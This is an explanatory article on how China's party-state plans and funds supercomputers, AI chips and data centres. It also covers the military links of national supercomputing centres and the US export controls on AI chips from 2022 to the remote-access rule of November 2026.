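# Chinese state sponsorship of advanced computing and its effects on AI safety and great-power competition

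## Who directs computing in China and with what money

China's Communist Party and government help plan, finance and build the country's supercomputers, AI chips and data centres. This sponsorship, in its modern form, began with research grants in the 1980s and now extends to chip factories and the price small firms pay for processor time. It matters for AI safety because computing is one of the main inputs to advanced AI, and whoever pays for it may influence how fast developers move and how much care they take. It also affects great-power relations, since the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022 and the two governments would have to make any serious agreement on dangerous AI.

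### What the computing is for

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Developers train it by running it over huge amounts of text, images or other data and adjusting the parameters a little at a time to correct its errors. Training a leading model occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model for users, called inference, takes far less computing per request but continues for as long as people use the model. A developer short of chips has to do less training to provide more inference, or the reverse. *Full Stack* (2025), a study of China's AI industrial policy by the American research institute RAND, reports that Chinese firms are in this position and that they ration computing power and cut the number and size of the jobs they run at one time.

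Training a large model depends on how fast the chips can exchange data as well as how many there are. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so engineers split the model and its data across many chips, which exchange partial results at nearly every step. If the links are slow, expensive processors sit idle. Ten thousand chips in one building with fast links can train a model that would be hard to train at all on the same chips scattered over fifty towns. The scattered chips are still useful for inference and smaller jobs.

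Officials state capacity in exaflops (EFLOPS). One exaflops is a billion billion, or 10^18, arithmetic operations a second. The figure is normally a peak, calculated by multiplying the number of chips by the most operations each could do if it never had to wait. A thousand chips that each peak at 10^15 operations a second therefore count as one exaflops, though they do less on real jobs. The figure also depends on numerical precision. Scientific simulation usually needs 64-bit numbers, while AI work can use 16 bits or fewer, and a typical AI chip does many more operations a second on short numbers than on long ones. An exaflops of supercomputing can therefore require a very different amount of hardware from an exaflops of AI computing.

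Chinese statistics make this hard to sort out. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and five other bodies issued the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (translated by Georgetown University's CSET, 2023) in October 2023. Its glossary combines general-purpose computing, supercomputing and "intelligent" computing (the kind suited to AI) into one total, without stating the numerical precision. *China's national computing plan targets 300 exaflops of compute* (Data Center Dynamics, 2023) noted that the method behind the official total was undisclosed. A rise in that total could come from new chips or from a new way of counting.

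### Who decides

The highest body that helps direct computing in China is the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission. The leadership set it up in 2023 at the level of the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Party. Ministers were to make up most of its members, as Naughton (2023) explained in an early paper on the reform. Its first director, Ding Xuexiang, belongs to the Standing Committee, trained in materials science and is close to President Xi Jinping. According to MacroPolo's *The Technocracy* (2024), the Commission can allocate money, unlike earlier coordinating groups. Those groups tended to end up pressing agencies of roughly equal rank to cooperate.

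Caixin Global's *Why China Is Restructuring Its Science and Tech Ministry* (2023) reported that the same reform, the third reorganisation of the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) in six years, would move many of its management duties to other ministries. But MOST also became the Commission's executive office, so its instructions now carry the authority of the top leadership. By December 2024 it had got MIIT, the environment ministry and the Chinese Academy of Engineering to accept the Commission's oversight of the state research projects they manage. MacroPolo still thought it far from guaranteed that the many institutes, firms and officials further down would carry out their roles.

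The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry, coordinates the national computing network. Part of its power comes from checking other ministries' major plans against the five-year plan, the state's published programme of economic goals, before the top leaders approve them. Provinces submit their own plans for the same check. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) sets the targets for computing capacity and regulates the telecoms industry.

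The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of public AI services. It is also involved in expanding computing, because it shares staff and offices with a Party body that co-issued the 2023 computing plan. This overlap might bring security concerns in early, or it might give the regulator a stake in growth. The plan's security section covers networks, data, supply chains and the reliable running of facilities, but not the behaviour of AI models.

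Much of the building happens below the level of central government. Provinces and cities provide sites, run investment funds and set up laboratories. *Innovation Ecosystems Theory Revisited* (Arenal, Armuña and colleagues, 2025) describes government as central to China's AI sector at regional and local level as well as national. The three big state telecoms companies, China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom, build and operate data centres. As businesses, they answer to the commission that supervises centrally owned firms. That commission also signed the 2023 plan.

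### From the 863 Program to the fifteenth five-year plan

In March 1986 four scientists wrote to Deng Xiaoping, then China's paramount leader, to propose a state programme in high technology. He approved it within two days, and it became known as the 863 Program, after the year and month of the proposal. The scientists had the American Strategic Defense Initiative in mind. The programme was meant to free China from dependence on foreign technology, and its grants helped produce the Loongson processors and the Tianhe supercomputers. In 2016 the government merged it and the 973 Program into the National Key R&D Program, whose projects the Party's new Commission now oversees.

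The 863 Program funded research, while the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council (China's cabinet) published in 2017, set a national goal of world leadership in AI by 2030. According to RAND, the economic aims for that year are an AI industry worth $100 billion and more than $1 trillion of added value in other industries. These aims mostly concern using AI in factories, hospitals and vehicles. RAND's researchers found less talk in Beijing than in Washington of a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks.

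The Party's Central Committee published its proposal for the fifteenth five-year plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, in October 2025. The National People's Congress, the legislature, approved the state version on 12 March 2026, according to the state news agency Xinhua. The plan mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the previous plan, according to a count by Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute in DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026).

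Chapter 12 of the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, in EUCLERA's English translation, sets out the Chinese government's computing aims. The government commits to speeding up work on national hub clusters, studying the feasibility of "ultra-large-scale" AI clusters, scheduling computing across the country, developing hardware and software that China controls, and lowering computing costs for small firms. It also commits to exploring routes to general AI. In chapter 14, it commits to AI risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but sets no numerical targets for them.

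None of the five-year plan's 20 headline indicators measures computing, and those under innovation are all "anticipatory" rather than binding. Under the plan, officials are to assign responsibility for binding targets to particular bodies, but pursue industrial goals by creating favourable policies. This fits a longer-term change. In 2006 the government changed the Chinese word for "plan" in the title from *jihua* to *guihua*, which the Tony Blair Institute's *What to Expect From China's New Five-Year Plan* treats as a move from prescription to guidance.

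Guidance does influence local officials, who if anything have responded to it too eagerly. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina forum, describes local governments racing to build data centres to meet digital targets, often with little regard for power supply or demand. She sees the new plan's call for "orderly" construction as an attempt to rein them in.

The United States shares this urgency. Chorzempa finds striking similarities between China's approach and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Both governments present AI as strategic competition, want to speed up its development and spread, and favour open-source models despite the safety risks. They differ most in method. American officials mainly want to remove rules they regard as obstacles, while Chinese officials want the state to help supply chips, computing networks and data.

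### How a goal becomes an order for chips

The planning cycle that ended in 2025 shows the route from start to finish.

1. The fourteenth five-year plan, adopted in 2021, made AI and digital infrastructure national priorities.
2. In October 2023 MIIT and its partners turned the priority into a target, more than 300 EFLOPS of total computing power by 2025, and urged local governments to write implementation plans of their own.
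3. In 2025 MIIT launched a campaign to improve computing infrastructure. CSET's *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology* (2025), another translation, shows the addressees: the industry departments and telecoms regulators of every province, and the relevant central state firms.
4. China Telecom, a central state firm, expanded its AI computing centre in the city of Wuhan by 300 units of equipment, according to the Digital China Summit (2025). Equipment of that sort runs on AI processors, so somebody had to buy chips.

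The timing of the Wuhan expansion and the company's ownership suggest that the expansion was a response to the ministry's campaign, but this is an inference, and commercial demand alone may explain it.

Government bodies have begun publishing plans for the next five-year cycle. On 7 September 2026 MIIT set a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing by 2030, according to the Henan government's *China releases 5-year development plan for information, communications sector* (2026). That is about six times the 1,590 EFLOPS that an MIIT vice-minister gave for 2025. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai unveils five-year plan for new industrialization and modern industrial system* (2026) describes the city's own industrial plan, which was published earlier, in late August, and includes high-performance computing chips among its aims. Cities evidently don't have to wait for the ministry's target,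 since both can work from the national plan.

### The money

The state has five main ways of paying for computing, or of getting others to pay:

- Research grants. The National Key R&D Program funds set tasks at universities, institutes and companies, and under the new plan companies are to take on more of them.
- State investment funds, which buy stakes in firms. The Big Fund does this for semiconductors, and a newer $8.2 billion fund does it for AI start-ups.
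- State-built data centres, whose owners rent out the capacity or pool it with that of private centres.
- Subsidised computing, often as vouchers that cut a firm's bill for processor time.
- Procurement preferences. In the fifteenth plan the government undertakes to buy more domestically developed technology, and it encourages public bodies to buy computing as a service, which gives suppliers a customer before the wider market exists.

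Bank credit may matter as much as any of these. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes in the DigiChina forum that some large Chinese banks aimed to increase loans to innovative companies by around 30% in 2026. Lending to small and medium technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025.

It is hard to say how much of this money is public. The largest figure in circulation is 3.8 trillion yuan ($566 billion) of investment by 2030, which appears in the Hangzhou government's *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (2026). That figure is a planning indicator for all information infrastructure, a much wider category than AI computing, and not a state budget for AI. Chinese documents also refer to attracting "social capital" into computing. A translator's note by CSET explains that the term covers any money from outside government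 budgets, which includes money from state-owned companies and state-run banks as well as private investment.

### Ownership, funding and guidance

The Chinese state can own a company, fund it or guide it, and people often confuse the three. The state owns China Telecom and can appoint its managers. It also funds some firms it does not own. According to RAND, these include Denglin Technology and Moore Threads, two chip designers that received state money to develop alternatives to Nvidia's programming software. The state guides nearly every company through plans, targets and official praise, including companies that have never had a grant.

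Most of the leading model developers are private. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu began as start-ups, while Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are large technology companies. A few developers, such as the Beijing Academy of AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, are public. RAND's researchers attribute most of the industry's growth to innovation at private firms and say state support makes a strong sector more competitive. They also found waste, for instance in how AI chips reach the companies that need them.

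Companies also influence the state. Chapter 10 of the fifteenth five-year plan calls for giving firms a larger role in national decisions on technology, and for giving companies that lead state projects more freedom to choose technical routes, pick partners and distribute funds. Ben Murphy, who manages CSET's translations, reads this as an admission that companies have been slow to turn breakthroughs from state universities and institutes into products. Such institutions produce a larger share of research breakthroughs in China than in the United States.

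Whether sponsorship weakens safety depends largely on whether the state owns a laboratory, funds it or only guides it. An owner can order a laboratory to release a model by a certain date. A funder can attach conditions to its money, which could as easily require testing as speed. Guidance works only through what managers expect the state to reward, and those expectations are difficult to observe from outside. Evidence that Chinese leaders want rapid progress in AI is easy to find, but it does not show that anyone told or paid a private developer to skip a safety test.

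## National supercomputers and their military users

The state's role is easiest to see in supercomputers, because public bodies own the largest ones. A supercomputer uses a fast network to join thousands of processors so they can work on one calculation, usually a simulation of something physical, such as weather, airflow over a wing or a nuclear explosion. China's armed forces have been involved from the beginning. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university in Changsha, has worked on supercomputers since 1978, according to a company profile in Intel's *Milky Way-2 Wins #1 Supercomputer in the World According to Top500.Org* (2013).

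### Yinhe, Tianhe and Sunway

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) completed Yinhe-1 in 1983. In a lecture on its machines, NUDT (2015) calls it the first Chinese supercomputer and classes it as a vector design. A vector processor applies one instruction to a row of numbers at once, which suits simulations that repeat the same calculation for every point on a grid. Since a military university developed Yinhe-1, the funding presumably came through the defence establishment. By 2000, with Yinhe-3, the university had moved to massively parallel machines, in which many processors each handle part of the problem. The later record-holders all work this way.

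Tianhe-2 made NUDT famous abroad. In June 2013 it took first place on the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, with a speed of 33.86 petaflops (a petaflops is a thousandth of an exaflops). TOP500 (2013) noted that it had arrived two years ahead of schedule. The 863 Program, Guangdong province and the city of Guangzhou sponsored the machine, which cost 2.4 billion yuan, or about $390 million. NUDT built it with Inspur, a Chinese server maker. Each of its 16,000 nodes held two Intel Xeon processors and three Intel Xeon Phi coprocessors, which handle the heavy arithmetic. NUDT designed the network between the nodes itself. The university said the machine was for simulation, analysis and "government security applications", though it was housed in a civilian computing centre in Guangzhou.

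Reliance on American chips was normal then. In November 2015, 108 of the 109 Chinese systems in the ranking used American processors.

Sunway TaihuLight, with 93 petaflops, replaced Tianhe-2 at the top of the TOP500 list in June 2016. A different builder, the National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering & Technology, made it for the national centre in Wuxi. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2016), it has 40,960 nodes, each with a single 260-core SW26010 processor designed and made in China. The central government, Jiangsu province and the city of Wuxi shared the reported cost of 1.8 billion yuan, which DatacenterDynamics says covered the building, research and software as well as the hardware. The stated uses were civilian: manufacturing, weather and earth modelling, life science and data analysis.

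### The American listings

The United States cut off Intel's supply of chips to Tianhe-2 before TaihuLight appeared. In February 2015 the Commerce Department put NUDT and the Guangzhou centre on the Entity List, a register of organisations that may receive controlled American goods only under licence. Officials were to judge licence applications for the Guangzhou centre case by case, according to the copy of the list in the University of Georgia's *Export Control*. Sun Yat-sen University and local governments had planned to double Tianhe-2's capacity that year, but the government in Washington refused Intel a licence to ship the chips.

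The United States added NUDT to the Entity List on nuclear grounds. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019), a rule from the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, states that NUDT had used American processors and boards in supercomputers "believed to support nuclear explosive simulation and military simulation activities".

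That 2019 rule added five more organisations. Two were the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which belonged to a research institute of the People's Liberation Army's General Staff, and Sugon, a computer maker that had publicly acknowledged military customers. The bureau named these two and NUDT as the leaders of China's effort to build exascale machines, which reach at least one exaflops. The other three additions were chip companies linked to Sugon by ownership, one of which designed x86 processors, a type Intel also makes.

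In April 2021 the bureau listed four more national supercomputing centres, at Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, and three chip organisations. One of the three is also known as Shenwei Micro, and the processors in the Sunway machines are called ShenWei. By then the restrictions covered not only buyers of American processors but also organisations designing Chinese replacements. In a statement published by the U.S. Department of Commerce (2021), the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, gave nuclear and hypersonic weapons as examples of what supercomputers help to develop. In both 2019 and 2021 the bureau set a "presumption of denial", so an exporter should expect to be refused.

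These listings are weaker evidence of military use than they may look. An organisation can be listed if there is "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it has acted against American interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. A committee of officials from several departments adds names by majority vote and removes them by unanimous vote. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) lists all seven organisations on the same ground, support for China's military actors, its military modernisation "and/or" its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, without specifying which centre did which. The 2019 rule is more informative because it cites ownership by the General Staff and a company's own statements about its customers, which others can check.

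China was developing its own supercomputer processors well before the Intel ban in 2015. Sunway BlueLight, installed at Jinan in 2011, used what TOP500 describes as a third-generation ShenWei processor, with 16 cores and a peak of about 140 gigaflops (billions of operations a second). The same builder's larger machine, TaihuLight, appeared little more than a year after the ban, which is too short a time to design a new processor and build a machine with 40,960 of them. Its chip was about 22 times as fast as BlueLight's but belonged to the same line.

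The ban's direct effect is clearer at Guangzhou, where NUDT still upgraded Tianhe-2, replacing the Xeon Phi coprocessors with its own Matrix-2000 chips. Chinese planners already wanted domestic processors for strategic reasons. After 2015 they also had a practical reason, because export controls could cut off the supply of American parts halfway through a project.

### Why the fastest machines left the ranking

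From 2022, Chinese institutions cut back their submissions to the TOP500 and then stopped. At least two machines thought to be in the exascale class stayed off the list: OceanLight, a newer Sunway system at Wuxi, and Tianhe Xingyi, which the Guangzhou centre unveiled in December 2023.

Tech Wire Asia (2026) connects the halt with the tightening of American controls, mainly because of the timing. Entries in the ranking usually give a machine's site, builder, processor and network, which could help an official decide whom to list next. The 2019 and 2021 rules had named several of the organisations behind China's earlier entries. An operator that still needed foreign parts or factories therefore had reason not to disclose these details. This motive is an inference, and there may have been others.

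When a machine has no official entry, outsiders estimate its speed from its design. TaihuLight's processor, for example, has 256 main cores that each do 8 operations per clock cycle, at 1.45 billion cycles a second, for a total of 2.97 trillion operations a second. Four management cores bring the total to 3.06 trillion, and multiplying by 40,960 processors gives a peak of about 125 petaflops. TaihuLight's measured speed was 93 petaflops, or 74% of that peak.

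The figures for OceanLight are less certain. According to an article carried by the Lifeboat Foundation, some of them came from a research paper about AI training that described a job running on more than 37 million cores. If those cores were only as fast as TaihuLight's, their combined peak would be about 0.44 exaflops. To reach one exaflops, each would have to be about 2.3 times as fast. The label "exascale" therefore depends on the assumed speed of the newer chip. The number of machines is also in doubt. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood thinks TaihuLight became the new Sunway system in 2021, but he points out that this would have meant replacing every processor and fitting 2.6 times as many nodes, so they may be separate machines.

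### LineShine

China returned to the TOP500 ranking in June 2026, in first place. LineShine, at the national centre in Shenzhen, reached 2.198 exaflops, more than 20% ahead of the American machine El Capitan. It was the first Chinese system to lead the list since TaihuLight, according to TOP500's *June 2026* (2026). TOP500 reported no change among the ten leading systems in the next edition, so OceanLight and Tianhe Xingyi were still missing.

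This time outsiders could check the figures against one another. The ranking uses a test called High Performance Linpack, which has the computer solve *n* linear equations in *n* unknowns with 64-bit numbers. The standard method takes about ⅔*n*³ operations, and dividing that by the running time gives the speed. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra 2026) gives *n* as 37,647,359. That implies about 3.6 × 10²² operations and, at the reported speed, a run of about four and a half hours. The table of equations would fill roughly 11 of the machine's 13 petabytes of memory, which is plausible. LineShine's 13,789,440 cores equal 45,360 processors with 304 cores each. At 60.3 trillion operations a second per processor, the peak is about 2.74 exaflops, which matches the figure in TOP500 (2026).

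A computer with a high Linpack score will not necessarily run other programs as fast. Many scientific programs spend most of their time fetching data from memory. On a second benchmark, designed to resemble such programs, LineShine reached 22 petaflops, or 1% of its Linpack speed. It still ranked first, because every leading machine is much slower on that test.

The Shenzhen centre had been on the Entity List for two years when work on LineShine's hardware began in 2023. TOP500 credits the builder as "Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center", one of the aliases in the 2021 listing. The listing did not prevent the project. It may have made it slower or more expensive, but judging that would require knowing who made the processors, and Dongarra writes that the manufacturer and the manufacturing process are undisclosed. TechSpot (2026) credited Huawei in its headline. The chip is a Chinese design but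 uses the instruction set of Arm, a British company.

The manufacturer's identity matters because LineShine's efficiency would be hard to achieve with an old manufacturing process. By Dongarra's figures, LineShine and El Capitan both deliver about 50 petaflops of Linpack speed per megawatt. China has resumed publishing its results but says little about its supply chain. Experts told Reuters that the result may reveal more about Beijing's wish to show self-sufficiency than about its position in AI (*China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer, but race not geared for*, 2026).

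### BaGuaLu and the limits of supercomputers for AI

The AI paper that revealed OceanLight's core count described BaGuaLu ("alchemist's pot"), a system for training very large models on that machine. Researchers from Alibaba, Tsinghua University, Zhejiang Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence presented it in 2022, so a private company and state-backed institutes worked together on a state machine. They used a "mixture of experts", a design that splits much of a model into many sub-networks and sends each piece of input through only a few of them. The number of parameters can then grow much faster than the amount of calculation per step. All the parameters must still be stored, and at 32 bits each, 14.5 trillion of them take up 58 terabytes before counting the working data needed for training, so the team spread the model across the whole machine.

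Accounts of what the team achieved differ by a factor of twelve. The South China Morning Post (2022) reported that it had trained a model with 174 trillion parameters, rivalling the number of synapses in a human brain. The article carried by the Lifeboat Foundation has the system running with 14.5 trillion parameters and able to scale to 174 trillion. The smaller claim is the team's own, along with a speed of more than one exaflops in mixed precision, which means that much of the arithmetic used short numbers. (For that reason it does not settle whether OceanLight is exascale by the 64-bit standard of the ranking.)

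Even 14.5 trillion parameters was some 80 times the size of GPT-3, the American language model of 2020. But BaGuaLu was an engineering test of whether one training job could keep an entire supercomputer busy, and the researchers found that it could. A useful model also needs good data and a training run long enough to learn from it, and the number of parameters is a particularly poor guide to ability in a mixture-of-experts model.

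China's leading developers still train mostly on clusters of AI chips, and LineShine's published specifications help explain why. Its processor draws 690 watts and peaks at 241 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs roughly four times as many using about the same power. LineShine's processor also has to support 64-bit simulation. The whole supercomputer peaks at about 11 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, equivalent to some 11,000 H100s and, very roughly, less than 1% of China's official intelligent computing capacity for 2025.

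Software is a further obstacle. Chi Xuebin, who helped run a computing centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said in 2014 that some users would need years, or even a decade, to write code for Tianhe-2. LineShine's builders have made programming easier by supporting PyTorch, the toolkit that most AI researchers use. But their hand-tuned code for "attention", a central operation in language models, ran on average more than 13 times as fast as the best existing version. Developers who move to an unusual machine may lose that much speed until someone tunes the code for it.

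Supercomputing centres also serve many users at once, which makes it hard to reserve a whole machine for one long training run. The AI work on LineShine is mostly scientific research. One group combines AI with a simulation of the Earth's atmosphere and oceans at a resolution of one kilometre. Another screened 10 trillion possible drug compounds in 22.6 hours. A third trains models to predict the forces between atoms. These models have billions of parameters, which makes them small by the standards of language models.

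National supercomputers are the most visible form of Chinese state sponsorship of advanced computing, but as far as the public record shows, they have contributed fairly little to the kind of AI that most worries safety researchers. They have contributed engineers and experience in building large systems, and they have given the armed forces computing power for their own purposes.

### Military-civil fusion and procurement

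Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between the civilian economy and the armed forces. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015, but supercomputing had worked in much this way for years. For example, a military university designed the Tianhe-2 supercomputer, civilian governments paid for much of it and a civilian centre housed it.

People have also moved between the military and civilian sides. Intel's 2013 announcement named Professor Lu Yutong as the contact at NUDT. According to Shenzhen Government Online (2026), she is now a professor at Sun Yat-sen University, directs the national centres in Shenzhen and Guangzhou, and was LineShine's chief designer. Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026) presents the machine as the university's achievement. Her career shows that skills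 learned at a military university now serve civilian centres, but it is not evidence that the armed forces use LineShine. The applications Dongarra describes are scientific and industrial, though such a report would be unlikely to mention weapons work.

The best-documented purchase of commercial chips by a part of the armed forces was for Tianhe-2, which used 32,000 Xeons and 48,000 Xeon Phis. The purchase was made openly, and Intel issued a press release celebrating the result. The Bureau of Industry and Security later found that NUDT had continued to procure goods after the 2015 listing, using the name Hunan Guofang Keji University and four unlisted addresses. The name did little to hide the university's identity, since *guofang keji* means "national defence science and technology". The bureau's rule does not specify the type or number of the goods, or what the university did with them.

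Similar gaps affect the procurement notices that Chinese military units publish, some of which concern commercial AI models and chips. Analysts rely on them heavily, and what they prove depends on the stage of the purchase:

- A call for bids shows that a unit wanted a product and expected to have the money for it.
- An award notice adds a supplier and often a price, so it is good evidence of a contract.
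- Neither shows that the goods arrived, that they worked or that soldiers use them for anything important. A language model might be drafting routine paperwork or helping to choose targets, and a short notice may fit both.

A procurement notice can also mislead readers about the developer of the model it names. The winning bidder is often a reseller or an integrator, a firm that combines other companies' products into a system. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters, the integrator does not need a contract with the developer, and the developer may not know about the sale. A tender that names a company's model is therefore weak evidence that the company works for the armed forces, and even weaker evidence that the state directed it to do so.

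Public tender notices also understate military use. They probably omit the most important uses, because armed forces do not advertise their most sensitive purchases. This is a serious gap for AI safety, because China's civilian AI rules exempt military systems and outsiders cannot see what testing the armed forces require instead.

### The American counterpart

The United States also builds supercomputers for nuclear weapons, and does so openly. El Capitan, which LineShine displaced, is at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where the government uses it to develop and maintain the nuclear stockpile. Both countries stopped explosive nuclear tests in the 1990s and have relied on simulation since. By the standard the Commerce Department applied to NUDT, El Capitan is a military supercomputer, and it runs on commercial chips, with four processors from the American company AMD in each of its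 11,520 nodes.

The United States objected to supplying a rival's weapons work, and one can accept that reasoning while recognising that China is not alone in doing such work. The two governments differ more in what they disclose than in the work itself. El Capitan's owner, main purpose and chip supplier are public, although its weapons calculations are secret. China's national centres present themselves as civilian, and their military work is known mostly from allegations by American officials. That makes it hard for either side to tell how much of the other's computing serves its armed forces.

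## American chip controls from 2022 to November 2026

The Entity List restricts sales to named organisations, which can try to buy under other names. In October 2022 the United States also began to restrict sales by product, requiring exporters to get a licence to send a sufficiently powerful AI chip to anyone in China, even an online retailer. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky et al., 2026) treats this as the decisive change in American policy, because it targeted the computing behind frontier AI, while earlier measures had targeted particular firms.

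### Closing gaps, 2022 to January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security said the 2022 controls were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". The rules therefore covered chipmaking machines as well as chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a wider aim of limiting the computing Chinese companies can get for frontier models, whether civilian or military. That description fits the rules better, since they apply to every buyer in China.

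The 2022 rule applied to a chip only if it exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, which it could sell in China without a licence. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the limit on link speed and judged chips by their calculating speed, both in total and relative to their size, which brought the H800 under control. The bureau also began to require licences for chips going to other countries if the buyer had its headquarters in China. It described the package as closing loopholes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023).

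In December 2024 the bureau also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which designers stack beside an AI processor because the processor sits idle unless data reaches it quickly. A Chinese company with a good processor of its own still had to get this memory, mostly from foreign suppliers. The new rule created eight control categories and revised eight others, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). It also extended the jurisdiction that the United States claims over foreign goods made with American technology or tools. The bureau added 140 organisations to the Entity List at the same time, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024).

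The Biden administration issued two more rules in its last days. One, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), dealt with foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs and may not know who will end up using them. It required foundries and chip packagers to carry out a set of checks and to presume that certain advanced chips were restricted AI chips unless they could show otherwise. The other, the bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have required licences for AI chips almost everywhere, sorted countries into tiers, and controlled the parameters of some advanced closed models. Industry and several allies protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the *Framework*, and it took eighteen months to produce a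 replacement.

### The H20 and H200: licences without deliveries

After export controls stopped Nvidia from selling the H800 in China, the company designed a slower chip for that market, the H20. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, and the company took a charge of several billion dollars on unsold stock. In July officials said they would grant licences. In December President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, which is far more powerful than the H20. It calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory.

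The rule that followed took effect on 15 January 2026 and replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the level of the H200 (Federal Register, 2026). The conditions are mostly meant to protect American customers. An exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay any American order or take up foundry capacity that American buyers need. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the Chinese recipient must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

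The same rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' facilities outside China. A Chinese firm therefore had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one it owned in Malaysia.

Counting American licences as Chinese computing power gives far too high a figure. Case-by-case review does not guarantee a licence, and even with one, the exporter still has to ship the chips and China has to let them in. By November 2026 the United States had granted some licences for the H200, but Nvidia confirmed that it had stopped shipping the chip to China, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Reuters reported on 5 November that Chinese officials, who were urging firms to buy domestic chips, had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong.

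### Renting chips abroad

Companies in China could also use Nvidia's best chips without bringing them into the country, by renting them abroad. A developer in Beijing could rent a cluster in Malaysia, send its data and programs over the internet, and download the trained model. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that from the early 2020s Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose in the ranking of importers of advanced American AI chips and were regularly in the top ten.

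Renting Chinese companies remote access to chips in third countries looked legal. The October 2023 rule restricted exports of chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not specify whether renting out the chips' computing power counted. The Bureau of Industry and Security had also advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this guidance.

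Sigrid Wang, an analyst at the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research, estimates that overseas data centres supplied about 30% of the AI computing available to Chinese firms, though there is no official count to check this against. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that the overseas capacity open to Chinese firms would grow from the equivalent of about one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. The 600,000 H200s that China did not admit would have equalled more than half of the projected capacity for the end of 2026.

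### The rule of 16 November 2026

The Commerce Department released an interim final rule on remote access on 16 November, three days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. It took effect on 19 November, and the public may comment until 19 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. An agency seldom says that others wrote its rule, and WilmerHale's lawyers read the phrase as a sign that departments had disagreed about issuing it.

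A company now needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, "significant" computing power to companies from China or other listed countries. A customer is from a listed country if it or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters there, so a Beijing firm's Singapore subsidiary counts as Chinese. "Significant" means more than 12 million in aggregate total processing performance (TPP).

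TPP stands for total processing performance. For a single chip it is the number of operations a second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The multiplication makes different precisions comparable, because a chip typically does about twice as many operations a second on numbers half as long. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the sum runs:

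- one H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832
- chips needed to reach the threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, close to the 750 that Reuters gave. Calculating from the chip's 16-bit speed, which is half as high, gives the same score. In the units Chinese planners use, 12 million TPP is 0.75 exaflops of 16-bit computing, a tiny fraction of China's official total for 2025. It is also small for a developer. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s, which would score about 32 million TPP.

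The total covers all the computing that a data centre provides to companies from the listed countries, so ten Chinese customers with 80 H100s each would exceed it together. It also covers "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance work between them as a single system. A developer might still rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. That could serve users of a finished model well enough, but a large training run would need fast connections between the sites, which would probably make them linked. The rule thus seems likely to hinder training more than inference, which matches its stated purpose. It is meant to stop companies from countries of concern using American chips "to train advanced SI models", in a passage quoted by Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. (SI, for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's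 term for advanced AI.)
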